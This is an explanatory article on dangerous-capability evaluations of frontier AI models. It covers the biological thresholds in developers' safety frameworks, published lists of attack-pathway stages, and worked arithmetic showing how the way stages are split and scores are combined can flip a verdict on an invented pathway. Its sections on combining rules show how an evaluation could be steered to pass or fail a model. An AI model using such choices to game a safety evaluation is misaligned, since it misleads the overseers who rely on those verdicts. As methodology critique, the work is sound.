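# How dividing an attack pathway into stages affects whether an AI model is judged dangerous

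## From an attack pathway to a verdict on a model

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for, among other things, the ability to help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. They cannot measure this ability by counting real attacks. For biology, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the base rate of successful sophisticated attacks in the modern era at effectively zero, and evaluators will not build a weapon to test whether a model helps. They therefore divide the attack into stages, test the model on some of them, and use the results to estimate how much it would help with the whole attack.

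A threat pathway is the sequence of things an attacker must accomplish, from first idea to harm. A stage is one part of the pathway that evaluators name and assess separately. A decomposition is a way of dividing the pathway into stages. A finer decomposition has more stages, and a coarser one has fewer.

Evaluators look for uplift, which is how much an AI model improves an actor's performance over a stated baseline, such as internet access alone. Uplift depends as much on the baseline as on the score with the model. If a novice completes a laboratory task 60% of the time with a model's help, the uplift is large if she completes it 20% of the time with only a search engine, but zero if she already completes it 60% of the time that way. Uplift also depends on the actor, and a model that makes a beginner a passable technician may not help a virologist at all.

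A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. These policies are usually called frontier safety frameworks, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company not to deploy a model above its "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Above its "Critical" threshold, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified sufficient safeguards. Under California law, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what counts as a violation.

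The verdict is the evaluator's conclusion: the model has crossed the threshold, it has not, or the evaluator cannot rule out that it has. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King, a vice president at Google DeepMind, said the company's models had not reached the critical level. "Cannot rule out" is the precautionary verdict, and it lets a developer strengthen its safeguards without claiming proof that the model needs them. OpenAI used those words about the cyber abilities of its model Astra on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the threshold. Oddly, the Preparedness Framework does not list "cannot rule out" among the options for OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which are to find a threshold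 crossed, to find it not crossed, or to ask for deeper research.

The argument for precaution is that clearing a dangerous model could do far more harm than restricting a safe one. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) rejects waiting for a biological incident before deciding how much protection is enough. The drawback is that the model withholds detailed laboratory help from legitimate users. Precaution also means the evaluator must show that a model is safe, so a stage that nobody tested counts against the model, whereas it would count in the model's favour if the evaluator had to show that the model is dangerous.

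### The current biological thresholds

OpenAI's wording comes from version 2 of its framework, dated April 2025. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert "to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if it can, once connected to tools and equipment, complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat "without human intervention". In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. By August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was rewriting the document because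 its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets one threshold, CB-1, for non-novel weapons and another, CB-2, for novel ones. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, CB-1 covers systems able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now a barrier to novel weapons. Anthropic explains that, with such a model, a well-resourced team could accomplish the "end-to-end agent design and deployment" for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote sets the baseline at a world with only the best AI models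 of 2023.

That CB-2 text is newer than the one Anterola and colleagues tabulate, which comes from version 3.2 of April 2026 and covers models that can "significantly help threat actors" towards weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) replaced it on 26 May "to better track the threat model of concern". Anterola and colleagues recount that Anthropic had conceded in April that, on a literal reading, many existing models already gave such help. The company thought that reading missed the risks its policy was about, and did not act on it. Someone applying the April text literally could still disagree about the same model with someone applying the July text literally.

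Google DeepMind's threshold is "CBRN uplift level 1", where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, a model reaches this level if, in "reference scenarios", it gives uplift to actors with limited or moderate resources and so leads to "additional expected harm" on a severe scale. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, adds a "tracked" level below the critical one. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, both levels concern actors with low to medium resources, but the tracked level is for "significant" harm and the critical level is for "severe" harm.

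Few of these words are defined with numbers. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it gives no figure for "meaningful". Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and criticized thresholds that use terms like "severe" without a measurable condition.

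### Whole outcomes, partial tests

The thresholds each describe a whole outcome, but they end at different points. OpenAI's High threshold ends with the creation of a threat, both of Anthropic's extend to deployment, and Google DeepMind's extends to expected harm. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. By that formula, a model could raise expected harm just by leading more people to try, without changing anyone's chance of success at any stage.

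Most tests cover much less than the whole pathway. The example in OpenAI's framework is a set of evaluations of how well a model supplies "critical and sensitive information" at each of five stages. But someone can have the information for a stage and still fail to complete it, especially where the obstacle is a lack of hands-on skill. Anterola and colleagues find that existing biological tests concentrate on planning and parts of the laboratory work, and that there are no agreed AI tests for formulation and delivery. An end-to-end test would score completion of the whole pathway, or a safe substitute for it, as a single outcome. The closest to this is a type of trial that Anthropic runs with experts, but it does not go beyond the laboratory, and outsiders cannot repeat it. End-to-end testing is easier in cybersecurity, where evaluators can build a simulated company network, have an AI agent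 attempt a 32-step attack, and count how often it reaches the end.

So an evaluator with a stack of biological test results still has several things to decide before there is a verdict.

- Which stages exist. Anterola and colleagues count the evasion of screening and surveillance as a stage of its own, for instance, whereas OpenAI's five stages end with release.
- How to score each stage. A score can come from an automated question set, from an expert's grade, or from a trial of people working with and without the model. OpenAI relies first on quick automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" fixed in advance, and can follow them with slower work such as laboratory studies.
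- How much each stage counts. The stage weight is a stage's share of influence on the combined result. An evaluator may state it openly, or the scoring may imply it: if 40 of 100 questions concern one stage and every question earns a point, that stage has a weight of 40% whether or not anyone meant it to.
- How to combine the stages. The combining rule turns stage results into one result, and it may be a product, an average, the lowest score, or a rule that any single stage suffices.
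- Where the line is. In its trials with experts Anthropic used a factor of two, fixed beforehand; "meaningful" and "significantly" leave the matter open.

OpenAI's framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" rather than a formula. One advantage is that a committee can discount a test it knows to be poor. But people who reach a verdict from a report in which four stages look alarming and two do not have still weighted and combined the stages, and nobody else can check how they did it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its biological assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions about the bioweaponization pathways".

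The claim examined here is that the verdict on a model can depend on how evaluators choose, score and weight the stages, how they combine the scores, and where they set the threshold for calling a model dangerous, even when the model's capabilities, its users and the baseline stay the same. These choices don't always change the verdict. For example, a model that helps nobody with anything shows no uplift however the pathway is divided.

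### An invented pathway of six tasks

As an example, suppose a pathway consists of six tasks that an attacker must complete in order. The tasks are unspecified, and the numbers below describe no real model or attack. Each success figure is a conditional stage probability, meaning the chance of completing that task given that the attacker has completed all the earlier ones. The two columns on the right follow 10,000 imaginary attempts and show how many are still going after each task.

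| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Factor | Attempts left without AI | Attempts left with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 8,000 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 4,000 | 8,640 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 2,400 | 7,776 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 960 | 3,888 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 240 | 972 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 120 | 486 |
| Whole pathway | 0.012 | 0.0486 | 4.05 | 120 | 486 |

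Multiplying down each column gives the bottom row. Without AI, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.012, or 1.2%. With AI the product is 0.0486, so the model multiplies the chance of completing the whole pathway by 4.05, although it improves no single task by more than a factor of 1.8. Anterola and colleagues use the same calculation for their biological pathway and point out that it is exact. The tasks need not be independent, because each probability already takes the earlier successes into account.

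Task 5 is the bottleneck, the stage whose low chance of success limits the chance of completing the whole pathway, and the model does not help with it. Anterola and colleagues are cautiously reassured by such bottlenecks, since large gains in planning may add little real risk while the physical stages stay hard. The table supports this view for the absolute level of risk but not for the relative increase. If the model made success certain in the first four tasks, tasks 5 and 6 would still limit the overall chance of success to 0.125, but that is more than ten times the chance without AI.

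The verdict depends on the rule used to judge the model. If the policy counts a doubling of the attacker's chances as dangerous, the model is well past the threshold. If the threshold is a 5% chance of completing the pathway, the model falls just short at 4.86%. An evaluator who looks only at the lowest stage score would report no uplift, because that score is 0.25 both with and without AI. One who flags any task whose chance of success rises by half or more would flag tasks 2 and 3.

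An evaluator who averages the six probabilities gets 0.51 without AI and 0.67 with it, an increase of less than a third, while the threshold is a doubling. No model could reach that threshold under this rule. Even if AI made all six tasks certain, so that every attempt succeeded, the average would rise only from 0.508 to 1, a factor of 1.97.

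## What counts as a stage

Unlike the invented example, which was already divided into six tasks, real pathways have no ready-made divisions, and published lists of stages divide them at different points.

*ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduces a biosecurity test for AI agents, recommends that each test task correspond to one step on a pathway to harm, so that evaluators can combine the results to estimate a model's chances of completing the whole pathway. Evaluators can only do this if they know what the steps are, so they have good reason to want a list.

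Many evaluators start from the five stages in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024; LLM stands for large language model). Specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote one research task for each stage. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on a later model, uses the same five and calls them "all the main stages". Anterola and colleagues derived six stages from these five after comparing them with two other biosecurity models.

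Other lists had other purposes. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lays out a chain for non-experts to follow when writing attack plans in a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was written for policymakers and matches each step to possible safeguards. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) presents a list for bacterial threats, developed with ten biosecurity experts as a basis for test questions. Ackerman and Behlendorf also worked on the Amazon study.

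| Source | Purpose of the list | Stages, in the published order |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research tasks for a trial with people | Ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation, release |
| Anterola and colleagues | Estimating the chance of a successful attack | Ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery, evasion |
| Gupta and colleagues (chemical and biological) | Attack plans for experts to grade | Choice of weapon type, choice of agent, choice of target, resource acquisition, production, weaponization, deployment, personal protection and circumvention of defences |
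| Batalis | Finding places for safeguards | Planning: ideation, research planning. Physical: acquiring materials, physical handling, release and exposure, potential spread |
| Ackerman and colleagues | Writing test questions | Decision to use a biological weapon, target selection, agent selection, acquisition, production, weaponization, delivery and execution, attack enhancement, operational security |

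Anterola and colleagues use six stages where OpenAI uses five. They dropped magnification, and none of their six descriptions mentions making an agent in quantity, which Gupta and colleagues and Ackerman and colleagues both count as production. They added evasion and enhancement (altering the agent). Ackerman and colleagues mark alteration as optional, and so does Batalis. It looks unnecessary in one of the scenarios that Anterola and colleagues treat as central, where a novice follows a published protocol for a known agent. If that novice can skip enhancement, multiplying by the chance of succeeding at it underestimates the chance of an attack.

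A longer list isn't necessarily more detailed at every point, either. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security firm Gray Swan sorted its test scenarios by 16 steps at which an attacker might be stuck. One of the 16 covers both weaponization and delivery, which are separate stages in Gupta and colleagues' list of eight. An evaluator can convert scores from a long list to a short one by merging stages only if every boundary in the short list is also in the long one.

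The lists also begin and end at different points. Ackerman and colleagues devote three of their nine categories, and 30 of their 117 tasks, to decisions the attacker makes before acquiring anything. OpenAI has one stage for these decisions, ideation. Batalis continues past release to the spread of infection from person to person, but calls both release and spread "outcomes" and uses "step" only for what comes before them.

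### Where to draw the line

Most of these lists are in chronological order, with each stage ending when the attacker can start the next, but the order is not strict. Gupta and colleagues put the choice of agent before the choice of target. Ackerman and colleagues put the target first, but note that either choice can influence the other. They found so many feedback loops and alternative routes that they called their list a "schema" instead of the usual "chain".

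Evaluators could instead start a new stage wherever the attacker needs a different skill. Gupta and colleagues recruited scientists to grade the technical side of each plan, and people with backgrounds in terrorism research, the military, intelligence or law enforcement to grade the operational side. Both panels graded every element of the participants' plans. In that study, each stage has both a technical and an operational side, so the difference in skill would not show where one stage ends.

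Another way to define stages is by type of barrier. Anterola and colleagues name a main barrier for each stage: information for ideation, tacit knowledge (know-how acquired through practice) for enhancement and formulation, institutions for evasion, and a mixture for acquisition and delivery. The type of barrier matters for AI because language models mainly lower informational barriers. But enhancement and formulation share the same main barrier, so dividing by barrier would make them a single stage. Anterola and colleagues also warn that laboratory automation may turn some physical obstacles into informational ones, so a division by barrier might need redrawing every few years. Ackerman and colleagues wanted something more durable, so they asked their experts for tasks that would stay much the same for at least five years.

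Batalis looks for points where defenders can intervene, and places the main boundary between planning and physical execution. During planning, developers can restrict what a model tells people, and during execution, suppliers can check who is buying. Batalis counts finding out how to deploy an agent as planning, although deployment itself comes near the end of the pathway. In OpenAI's trial, which tested only access to information, the same research would fall under release.

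These grounds can divide the invented pathway in very different ways. Suppose that tasks 1 and 2 require information, task 3 requires materials, tasks 4 and 5 require hands-on skill, and task 6 requires getting past an institution. Suppose also that a beginner could manage tasks 1, 3 and 6, that tasks 2, 4 and 5 require a specialist, and that defenders can intervene only at tasks 3 and 6.

| Ground for the division | Tasks in each stage | Number of stages |
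|---|---|---|
| Order in time | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 / 6 | 6 |
| Skill required | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4–5 / 6 | 5 |
| Type of barrier | 1–2 / 3 / 4–5 / 6 | 4 |
| Each stage ends where defenders can intervene | 1–3 / 4–6 | 2 |
| Planning, then physical work | 1–2 / 3–6 | 2 |

The attacker does the same six tasks in every row. Even the two rows that divide the tasks into two stages put task 3 in different stages, so a report that a model "helps with the first stage" would mean different things under each.

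### Stages, tasks, barriers and metrics

A stage needs its own outcome. An evaluator should be able to describe, without mentioning a test or an AI model, what it means for the attacker to have completed the stage. Otherwise the stage's conditional probability does not refer to a defined event. A stage differs from a task, which is one activity within it; from a barrier, which makes it hard to complete; and from a scoring metric, which measures how well someone did.

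The terms "stage" and "task" are easy to mix up because evaluators use "task" differently. OpenAI's trial had five stages, five tasks and five metrics, which were accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty. Each task was a research exercise that stood in for a whole stage. Ackerman and colleagues use "task" to mean an activity of the attacker, and they list 24 tasks under acquisition alone. Each task is divided into queries, which are questions an attacker might ask to complete it, and each query into prompts that someone would type into a model. An evaluator who reports testing a model on acquisition could therefore mean one exercise or questions drawn from 24 tasks.

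Scoring can also hide a small pathway inside a stage. OpenAI gave participants no accuracy points for the advanced steps in a section if they had missed a preliminary one. In the Amazon study, participants filled in subcategories of each element, but Gupta and colleagues told the graders to give one rating to a whole element, such as production, which covered both small-scale and larger-scale work.

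### Evasion, troubleshooting and the decision to attack

An attacker has to keep evading detection until the attack is over, so evasion is never complete partway along the pathway. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge this: they list operational security as their ninth category and note that it spans all stages.

Anterola and colleagues put evasion last, after delivery, and include in it getting past the screening of DNA orders. But they have already named screening as a barrier to acquisition, which is when it takes place. An evaluator who lowered the chance of success at both stages because of screening would count one obstacle twice. The evasion stage also includes avoiding attribution, meaning that investigators fail to identify the attacker. Attribution may matter for deterrence, but it doesn't undo the attack.

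Gupta and colleagues also include evasion in two places. It is part of the last element in the chain, and the operational graders rate each element on it. They don't multiply the two together, so evasion isn't double counted in their results. In OpenAI's trial, evasion is not a stage, but a participant could earn marks for innovation in the acquisition task by finding a new way around supplier screening.

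It is cleaner to treat detection as one of the ways to fail at every stage than to make evasion a separate stage. If the police had a 10% chance of catching the attacker at each of the six invented tasks, the attacker would get through all six undetected about 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). An evaluator could still list evasion as a seventh stage, but would have to give it a probability of 0.53 and leave detection out of the estimates for the other six.

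People use troubleshooting skills in several stages. Batalis describes how a failed experiment can send researchers back to look for another protocol, redesign a molecule or order different materials. Ackerman and colleagues put testing and verification under both acquisition and production. Anterola and colleagues match one of the troubleshooting tests they review to three stages and another to two. Counting such a test under only one stage will miss some of the model's help, but entering the same score under three stages makes one test look like three pieces of evidence.

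Because an attacker can troubleshoot and try again, a stage probability also needs a stated number of tries. In the invented example, the attacker completes task 4 without AI 40% of the time. If that is the chance of success on one try, and a second try has the same independent chance, the chance of succeeding within two tries is 64%.

Most lists of stages omit the decision to attack. Ackerman and colleagues include the decision to pursue a biological weapon because access to a model might make someone more confident of success, and so more willing to try. Batalis includes it under ideation and thinks defenders can act at this stage, since people who expect to fail or be caught may never start. Gupta and colleagues list the choice of weapon type, agent and target, but the study's organisers made all three choices for the participants and gave them a persona with motives for attacking, so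 the study could not show whether a model affects the decision to attack.

Deciding to attack has an outcome, but an attacker doesn't succeed or fail at it, so it fits better in another part of the expected-harm formula, the number of attempts per year. Leaving it off the list of stages causes no problem as long as someone estimates that number. Anterola and colleagues give it no value in their biological model, so the model doesn't account for AI's effect on the decision to attack.

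### Untested stages and unlisted stages

Evaluators sometimes list a stage but have no test for it. Anterola and colleagues match seven kinds of test to their six stages, but none of the tests is specific to delivery or covers evasion. Their table shows Anthropic's trials with experts extending to delivery, although those trials do not go beyond the laboratory. Ackerman and colleagues list acquiring knowledge and expertise as an element but say it requires no tasks, so it has no test questions of its own.

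Readers can see gaps like these and allow for them. Suppose an evaluator lists task 5 of the invented pathway but cannot test it with AI, and assumes only that the model doesn't make the attacker worse at it. The chance of completing the task with AI is then between 25% and 100%. The chance of completing the whole pathway is between 4.86% and 19.4%, which means the model multiplies the attacker's chances by between 4 and 16. From this wide range, readers can see how much the result depends on the missing test.

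An evaluator who never listed task 5 would in effect treat success at it as certain, with or without the model. The chance with AI would then be 19.4%, with no range, and the factor would stay at 4.05. Leaving out task 2, where the model helps most, raises the chance with AI from 4.86% to 5.4%, enough to cross a 5% threshold, but lowers the factor from 4.05 to 2.25. The model then looks more dangerous under a rule based on the chance with AI, but less dangerous under a rule based on the factor.

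Gupta and colleagues handle omissions well by naming phases they left out (attack enhancement, the attacker's escape, warnings and messages after the attack) and asking other researchers to specify their scope in the same way. By contrast, someone who read only the phrase "all the main stages" in the *GPT-4o System Card* would not learn that other researchers list evasion separately. Security concerns can limit such openness. Ackerman and colleagues named their last four categories but withheld most of the detail beneath them to avoid helping attackers, so the public cannot check that part of the list for gaps.

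Whether a stage counts as tested can depend on which list of stages the evaluator uses. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific built a set of long-form questions about biological threats. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5 had reached the ceiling on these questions at "all 5 stages", but when they match tests to their own stages, they assign the whole set to a single stage, ideation. They don't explain the choice, though it makes sense if they regard written answers as evidence about information and planning. A developer with only this test could claim to have covered all five stages on OpenAI's list, but only one of the six on Anterola and colleagues' list.

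### The event tree of 2006

The US government had already tried dividing bioterrorism into many small steps. According to the National Academies, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment on 31 January 2006 and published the report that October. DHS used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each uncertain event, such as which agent the attackers choose or whether they manage to obtain it. Analysts assign a probability to every branch and multiply the probabilities along each path to get the chance of that outcome. Unlike a single list of stages, a tree can show alternative routes, but each added event creates more branches that need probabilities.

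DHS asked the National Research Council to review the assessment. The Council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), describes needlessly complicated probability models, models with "fidelity far exceeding existing data", and mathematical and statistical mistakes that corrupted the results. DHS replied that it would incorporate all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions.

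The criticism about data applies to AI evaluations too. A list of 117 tasks is a sensible basis for writing questions. But an evaluator who wanted the chance of success for each task, with and without AI, would need 234 probabilities and could get almost none of them from observation. Anterola and colleagues have only six stages but would still have to rely on expert judgement.

The National Research Council also questioned DHS's use of fixed probabilities to model terrorists' behaviour. Fixed probabilities can reasonably describe equipment failure, but terrorists can change their plans when defenders block one route. A list of stages that includes the choice of agent or target has the same problem. If an AI model makes one agent much easier to produce, attackers may switch to it, which changes their chances at every later stage.

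## How merging or splitting stages changes the combined result

Evaluators need a rule for combining the scores from each stage. Multiplying the scores gives the same result wherever the boundaries between stages fall. Under the other common rules, an evaluator can change the verdict by merging two stages or splitting one, even if the model hasn't changed.

Let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the conditional stage probabilities of an n-stage pathway. Let s₁, s₂, …, sₙ be any other score for the same stages, such as how many times more likely the attacker is to pass each stage with AI than without it.

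| Rule | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Product | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | Chance of completing the whole pathway |
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | Success at an average stage |
| Geometric mean | (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | The score that would give the same product if every stage had it |
| Lowest stage | min(p₁, …, pₙ) | Success at the hardest stage |
| Any stage suffices | max(s₁, …, sₙ) ≥ line | Whether at least one stage reaches the line |
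| Every stage required | min(s₁, …, sₙ) ≥ line | Whether all stages reach the line |

"Every stage required" is a rule about evidence, and it is easy to confuse with the fact that an attacker has to complete every stage. Because the attacker has to complete them all, the stages' chances of success are multiplied. If six stages each have a 50% chance of success, every stage meets a 50% threshold, but only one attempt in 64 completes all six.

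The rules also differ in how far a high score at one stage can make up for a low score at another. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) covers this range with the power mean: raise each score to a power r, average the results, and take the r-th root. With r = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, where high scores offset low ones in direct proportion. As r approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as r falls further, low scores count for more until only the lowest matters. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI, points out that a single zero makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other scores. With the arithmetic mean, good scores in planning could hide a stage that nobody can pass.

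*Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (2026), a method for modelling strategic scenarios, recommends measuring a coalition's strength by the mean score for averaged tendencies, the highest score where one member's best effort is enough, and the lowest where the weakest member limits everyone. An attack pathway most resembles the weakest-member case, but the lowest score ignores the other stages, where the attacker can also fail.

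### Why the product stays the same

Take two neighbouring stages. Let A mean that the attacker has completed everything before them, B that he completes the earlier of the two, and C that he completes the later one. An evaluator who keeps them separate multiplies P(B | A) by P(C | A and B). An evaluator who merges them needs the chance of completing both, P(B and C | A). The chain rule of probability gives

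P(B and C | A) = P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The merged stage's score is therefore exactly the product of the two separate scores, so replacing those two scores with the merged one leaves the full product unchanged. Splitting a stage reverses a merge, and repeated merges and splits can produce every possible division. The proof holds both with and without AI, so the ratio of the two products also stays the same.

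In the invented pathway of six tasks, 7,776 of the 10,000 attempts with AI survive task 3 and 972 survive task 5. A stage that merges tasks 4 and 5 has a score of 972 / 7,776 = 0.125, which is the product of their separate scores, 0.50 × 0.25.

Only the product of the stage scores, or something calculated from it alone, stays the same for every pathway when stages are merged or split. An evaluator can keep merging stages until the whole pathway is a single stage, whose score is the product. A rule that gives the same result after every merge must therefore depend only on the product. The geometric mean also depends on the number of stages, while the arithmetic mean and the lowest stage score depend on the individual scores.

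Merging phases can change the combined result when evaluators average the probabilities instead of multiplying them. In Anterola and colleagues' illustrative figures for cyberattacks, the pathway for taking over a company network has eight phases, and the first, reconnaissance, has a probability of 1. Merging it with the next phase lowers the average from 0.75 to 0.71 but leaves the product at 0.084. Their phishing pathway has only three phases, with an average of 0.55 and a product of 0.10. The network takeover therefore looks much easier than phishing by the average, but slightly harder by the product.

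Murray, Quarks and colleagues (*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 2025) multiply conditional probabilities in nine models of cyberattacks. They note that the order of multiplication need not match the order of the attack. Published lists of stages in biological attacks differ on whether the choice of target comes before or after the choice of agent, but the product would be the same either way, as long as each probability is conditional on the choices listed before it. To make the estimates easier, Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate each tactic's probability conditional only on the previous tactic. This is safe if nobody can complete a tactic without completing all the earlier ones, but otherwise dependence between tactics can distort the result.

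### When a split does change the product

The proof assumes that the attacker has to complete every part of a split stage. If the parts are alternatives, the attacker needs only one. If two independent routes succeed with probabilities a and b, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Murray and colleagues use this formula when any one of several techniques is enough to accomplish a tactic.

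Anterola and colleagues use it for acquisition and delivery, because an attacker may have several ways of doing each. They warn that an evaluator who enters one small probability, as if there were a single route, will understate the chance of an attack. They admit that experts disagree about whether there are enough interchangeable routes for this to matter.

Suppose task 3 of the invented pathway has two routes. Without AI, they work 50% and 20% of the time, so at least one works 60% of the time, as in the original example. With AI, they work 80% and 50% of the time, so at least one works 90% of the time. The table shows how the result for the whole pathway changes if an evaluator gets the structure wrong.

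| Treatment of task 3 | Whole pathway without AI | Whole pathway with AI | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two alternative routes (correct) | 1.20% | 4.86% | 4.05 |
| Better route only | 1.00% | 4.32% | 4.32 |
| Both routes listed as consecutive stages | 0.20% | 2.16% | 10.8 |

Both mistakes lower the calculated chance of success and raise the apparent improvement. The opposite mistake is to use the formula for alternatives on stages the attacker must complete in sequence. That formula gives a success rate above 99.99% when applied to all six tasks with AI.

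Practical shortcuts can also make the product of the stage probabilities depend on how the pathway is divided. Experts in the study by Murray and colleagues gave 50 best guesses for a single type of ransomware attack, each with a range and a rationale. To reduce the work, the researchers did not ask for estimates on any factor whose baseline probability was at least 85%. If such a factor keeps its baseline value, the error at any one step is small, because no model can raise a probability of 85% by more than a factor of 1.18.

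Small chances of failure compound across steps, so splitting a task can hide AI's effect on it. Suppose someone splits task 3 into four steps, each with an 88% chance of success without AI. The chance of completing all four is still about 60%, but each step is now above the cut-off, so nobody estimates AI's effect on any of them. The model's 1.5-fold improvement on task 3 is left out, and the factor for the whole pathway falls from 4.05 to 2.7. Murray and colleagues took their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, an existing catalogue of attack methods, which at least kept them from choosing steps to suit a result.

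### One model under three decompositions

Suppose three evaluators agree on every number in the invented example but divide the pathway differently. The first treats each of the six tasks as its own stage, the second uses three stages, and the third uses two.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages: tasks 1–3 | 0.24 | 0.7776 | 3.24 |
| Three stages: tasks 4–5 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
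| Three stages: task 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Two stages: tasks 1–3 | 0.24 | 0.7776 | 3.24 |
| Two stages: tasks 4–6 | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 1.25 |

The next table applies seven tests to these scores. The lines, like the tasks, are invented. The last column covers every way of dividing the six tasks without changing their order. An evaluator can keep or remove each of the five boundaries between tasks, so there are 2⁵ = 32 divisions.

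| Rule and line | Six stages | Three stages | Two stages | Divisions that cross, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product at least doubled by AI | 4.05: crosses | 4.05: crosses | 4.05: crosses | 32 |
| Product at least 10% | 4.86%: no | 4.86%: no | 4.86%: no | 0 |
| Arithmetic mean at least 0.6 | 0.668: crosses | 0.468: no | 0.420: no | 12 |
| Geometric mean at least 0.6 | 0.604: crosses | 0.365: no | 0.220: no | 1 |
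| Lowest stage at least 0.2 | 0.25: crosses | 0.125: no | 0.0625: no | 8 |
| Any stage improved at least twofold | 1.80: no | 3.24: crosses | 3.24: crosses | 24 |
| Every stage improved at least 1.2-fold | 1.00: no | 1.00: no | 1.25: crosses | 8 |

Splitting a pathway into more stages can make an evaluation stricter or more lenient, depending on how the stage scores are combined. An evaluator who wanted this model to cross a danger threshold could use six stages with the arithmetic mean, or two stages with "every stage required". Using two stages with the arithmetic mean, or six with "every stage required", would keep the model below the threshold.

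Most of the pattern arises because probabilities and improvement factors respond differently to merging. A merged stage's probability is the product of its parts' probabilities, which are at most 1, so it is never higher than any of them. This is why the lowest stage probability falls from 0.25 to 0.0625. Improvement factors also multiply, but they are at least 1 if the model never hinders the attacker, so merging never lowers them. The factors for the first three tasks are 1.2, 1.8 and 1.5, all below 2, but their product is 3.24. On tasks 4 to 6, merging hides the two tasks where the model gives no help.

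If the model misleads the attacker at one task, merging that task with another can hide an improvement. For example, if the model multiplies the chance of success by 1.8 at the first task and halves it at the second, the merged stage has a factor of 0.9.

Merging stages can raise or lower the arithmetic mean. The mean falls in the three-stage and two-stage divisions mainly because tasks 1 to 3, which all score 0.9 or more, now count once instead of three times. If the evaluator keeps those tasks separate and merges tasks 4 to 6, the mean rises above its six-stage value to 0.706. In general, merging two stages with scores p and q raises the mean whenever p + q − pq is less than the current mean. Merging low-scoring stages therefore tends to make the attacker look more capable.

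One of the results that cross the 0.2 threshold, the lowest value among the six stages, is the same with and without AI. An attacker with no model already crosses the threshold, so this result is not evidence that the model adds danger. Anyone who uses such a threshold needs to show the result without AI next to the result with it.

### Relative and absolute lines

Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the same product wherever the stage boundaries are drawn, but evaluators still have to choose a threshold to compare it with. In the first two rows of the grid, the evaluators agree on every probability, yet the model crosses the threshold of a twofold improvement and falls short of the threshold of 10% success.

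The two thresholds can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a different pathway is much easier, and a model raises the chance of completing it from 40% to 60%. That 1.5-fold increase falls short of the twofold threshold, but 60% is far above the absolute threshold of 10%. The chance was already above 10% without the model, so the absolute threshold alone can't show what the model contributed.

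The increase in expected harm depends on the difference between the chances of success with and without the model. If there are 100 attempts a year and the model changes neither the number of attempts nor the harm from each success, it adds 3.66 successful attacks a year on the harder pathway and 20 on the easier one. The ratio of the two chances, however, is larger for the harder pathway. Google DeepMind's "additional expected harm" should therefore be measured as a difference, while the factor of two in Anthropic's expert trials is a ratio.

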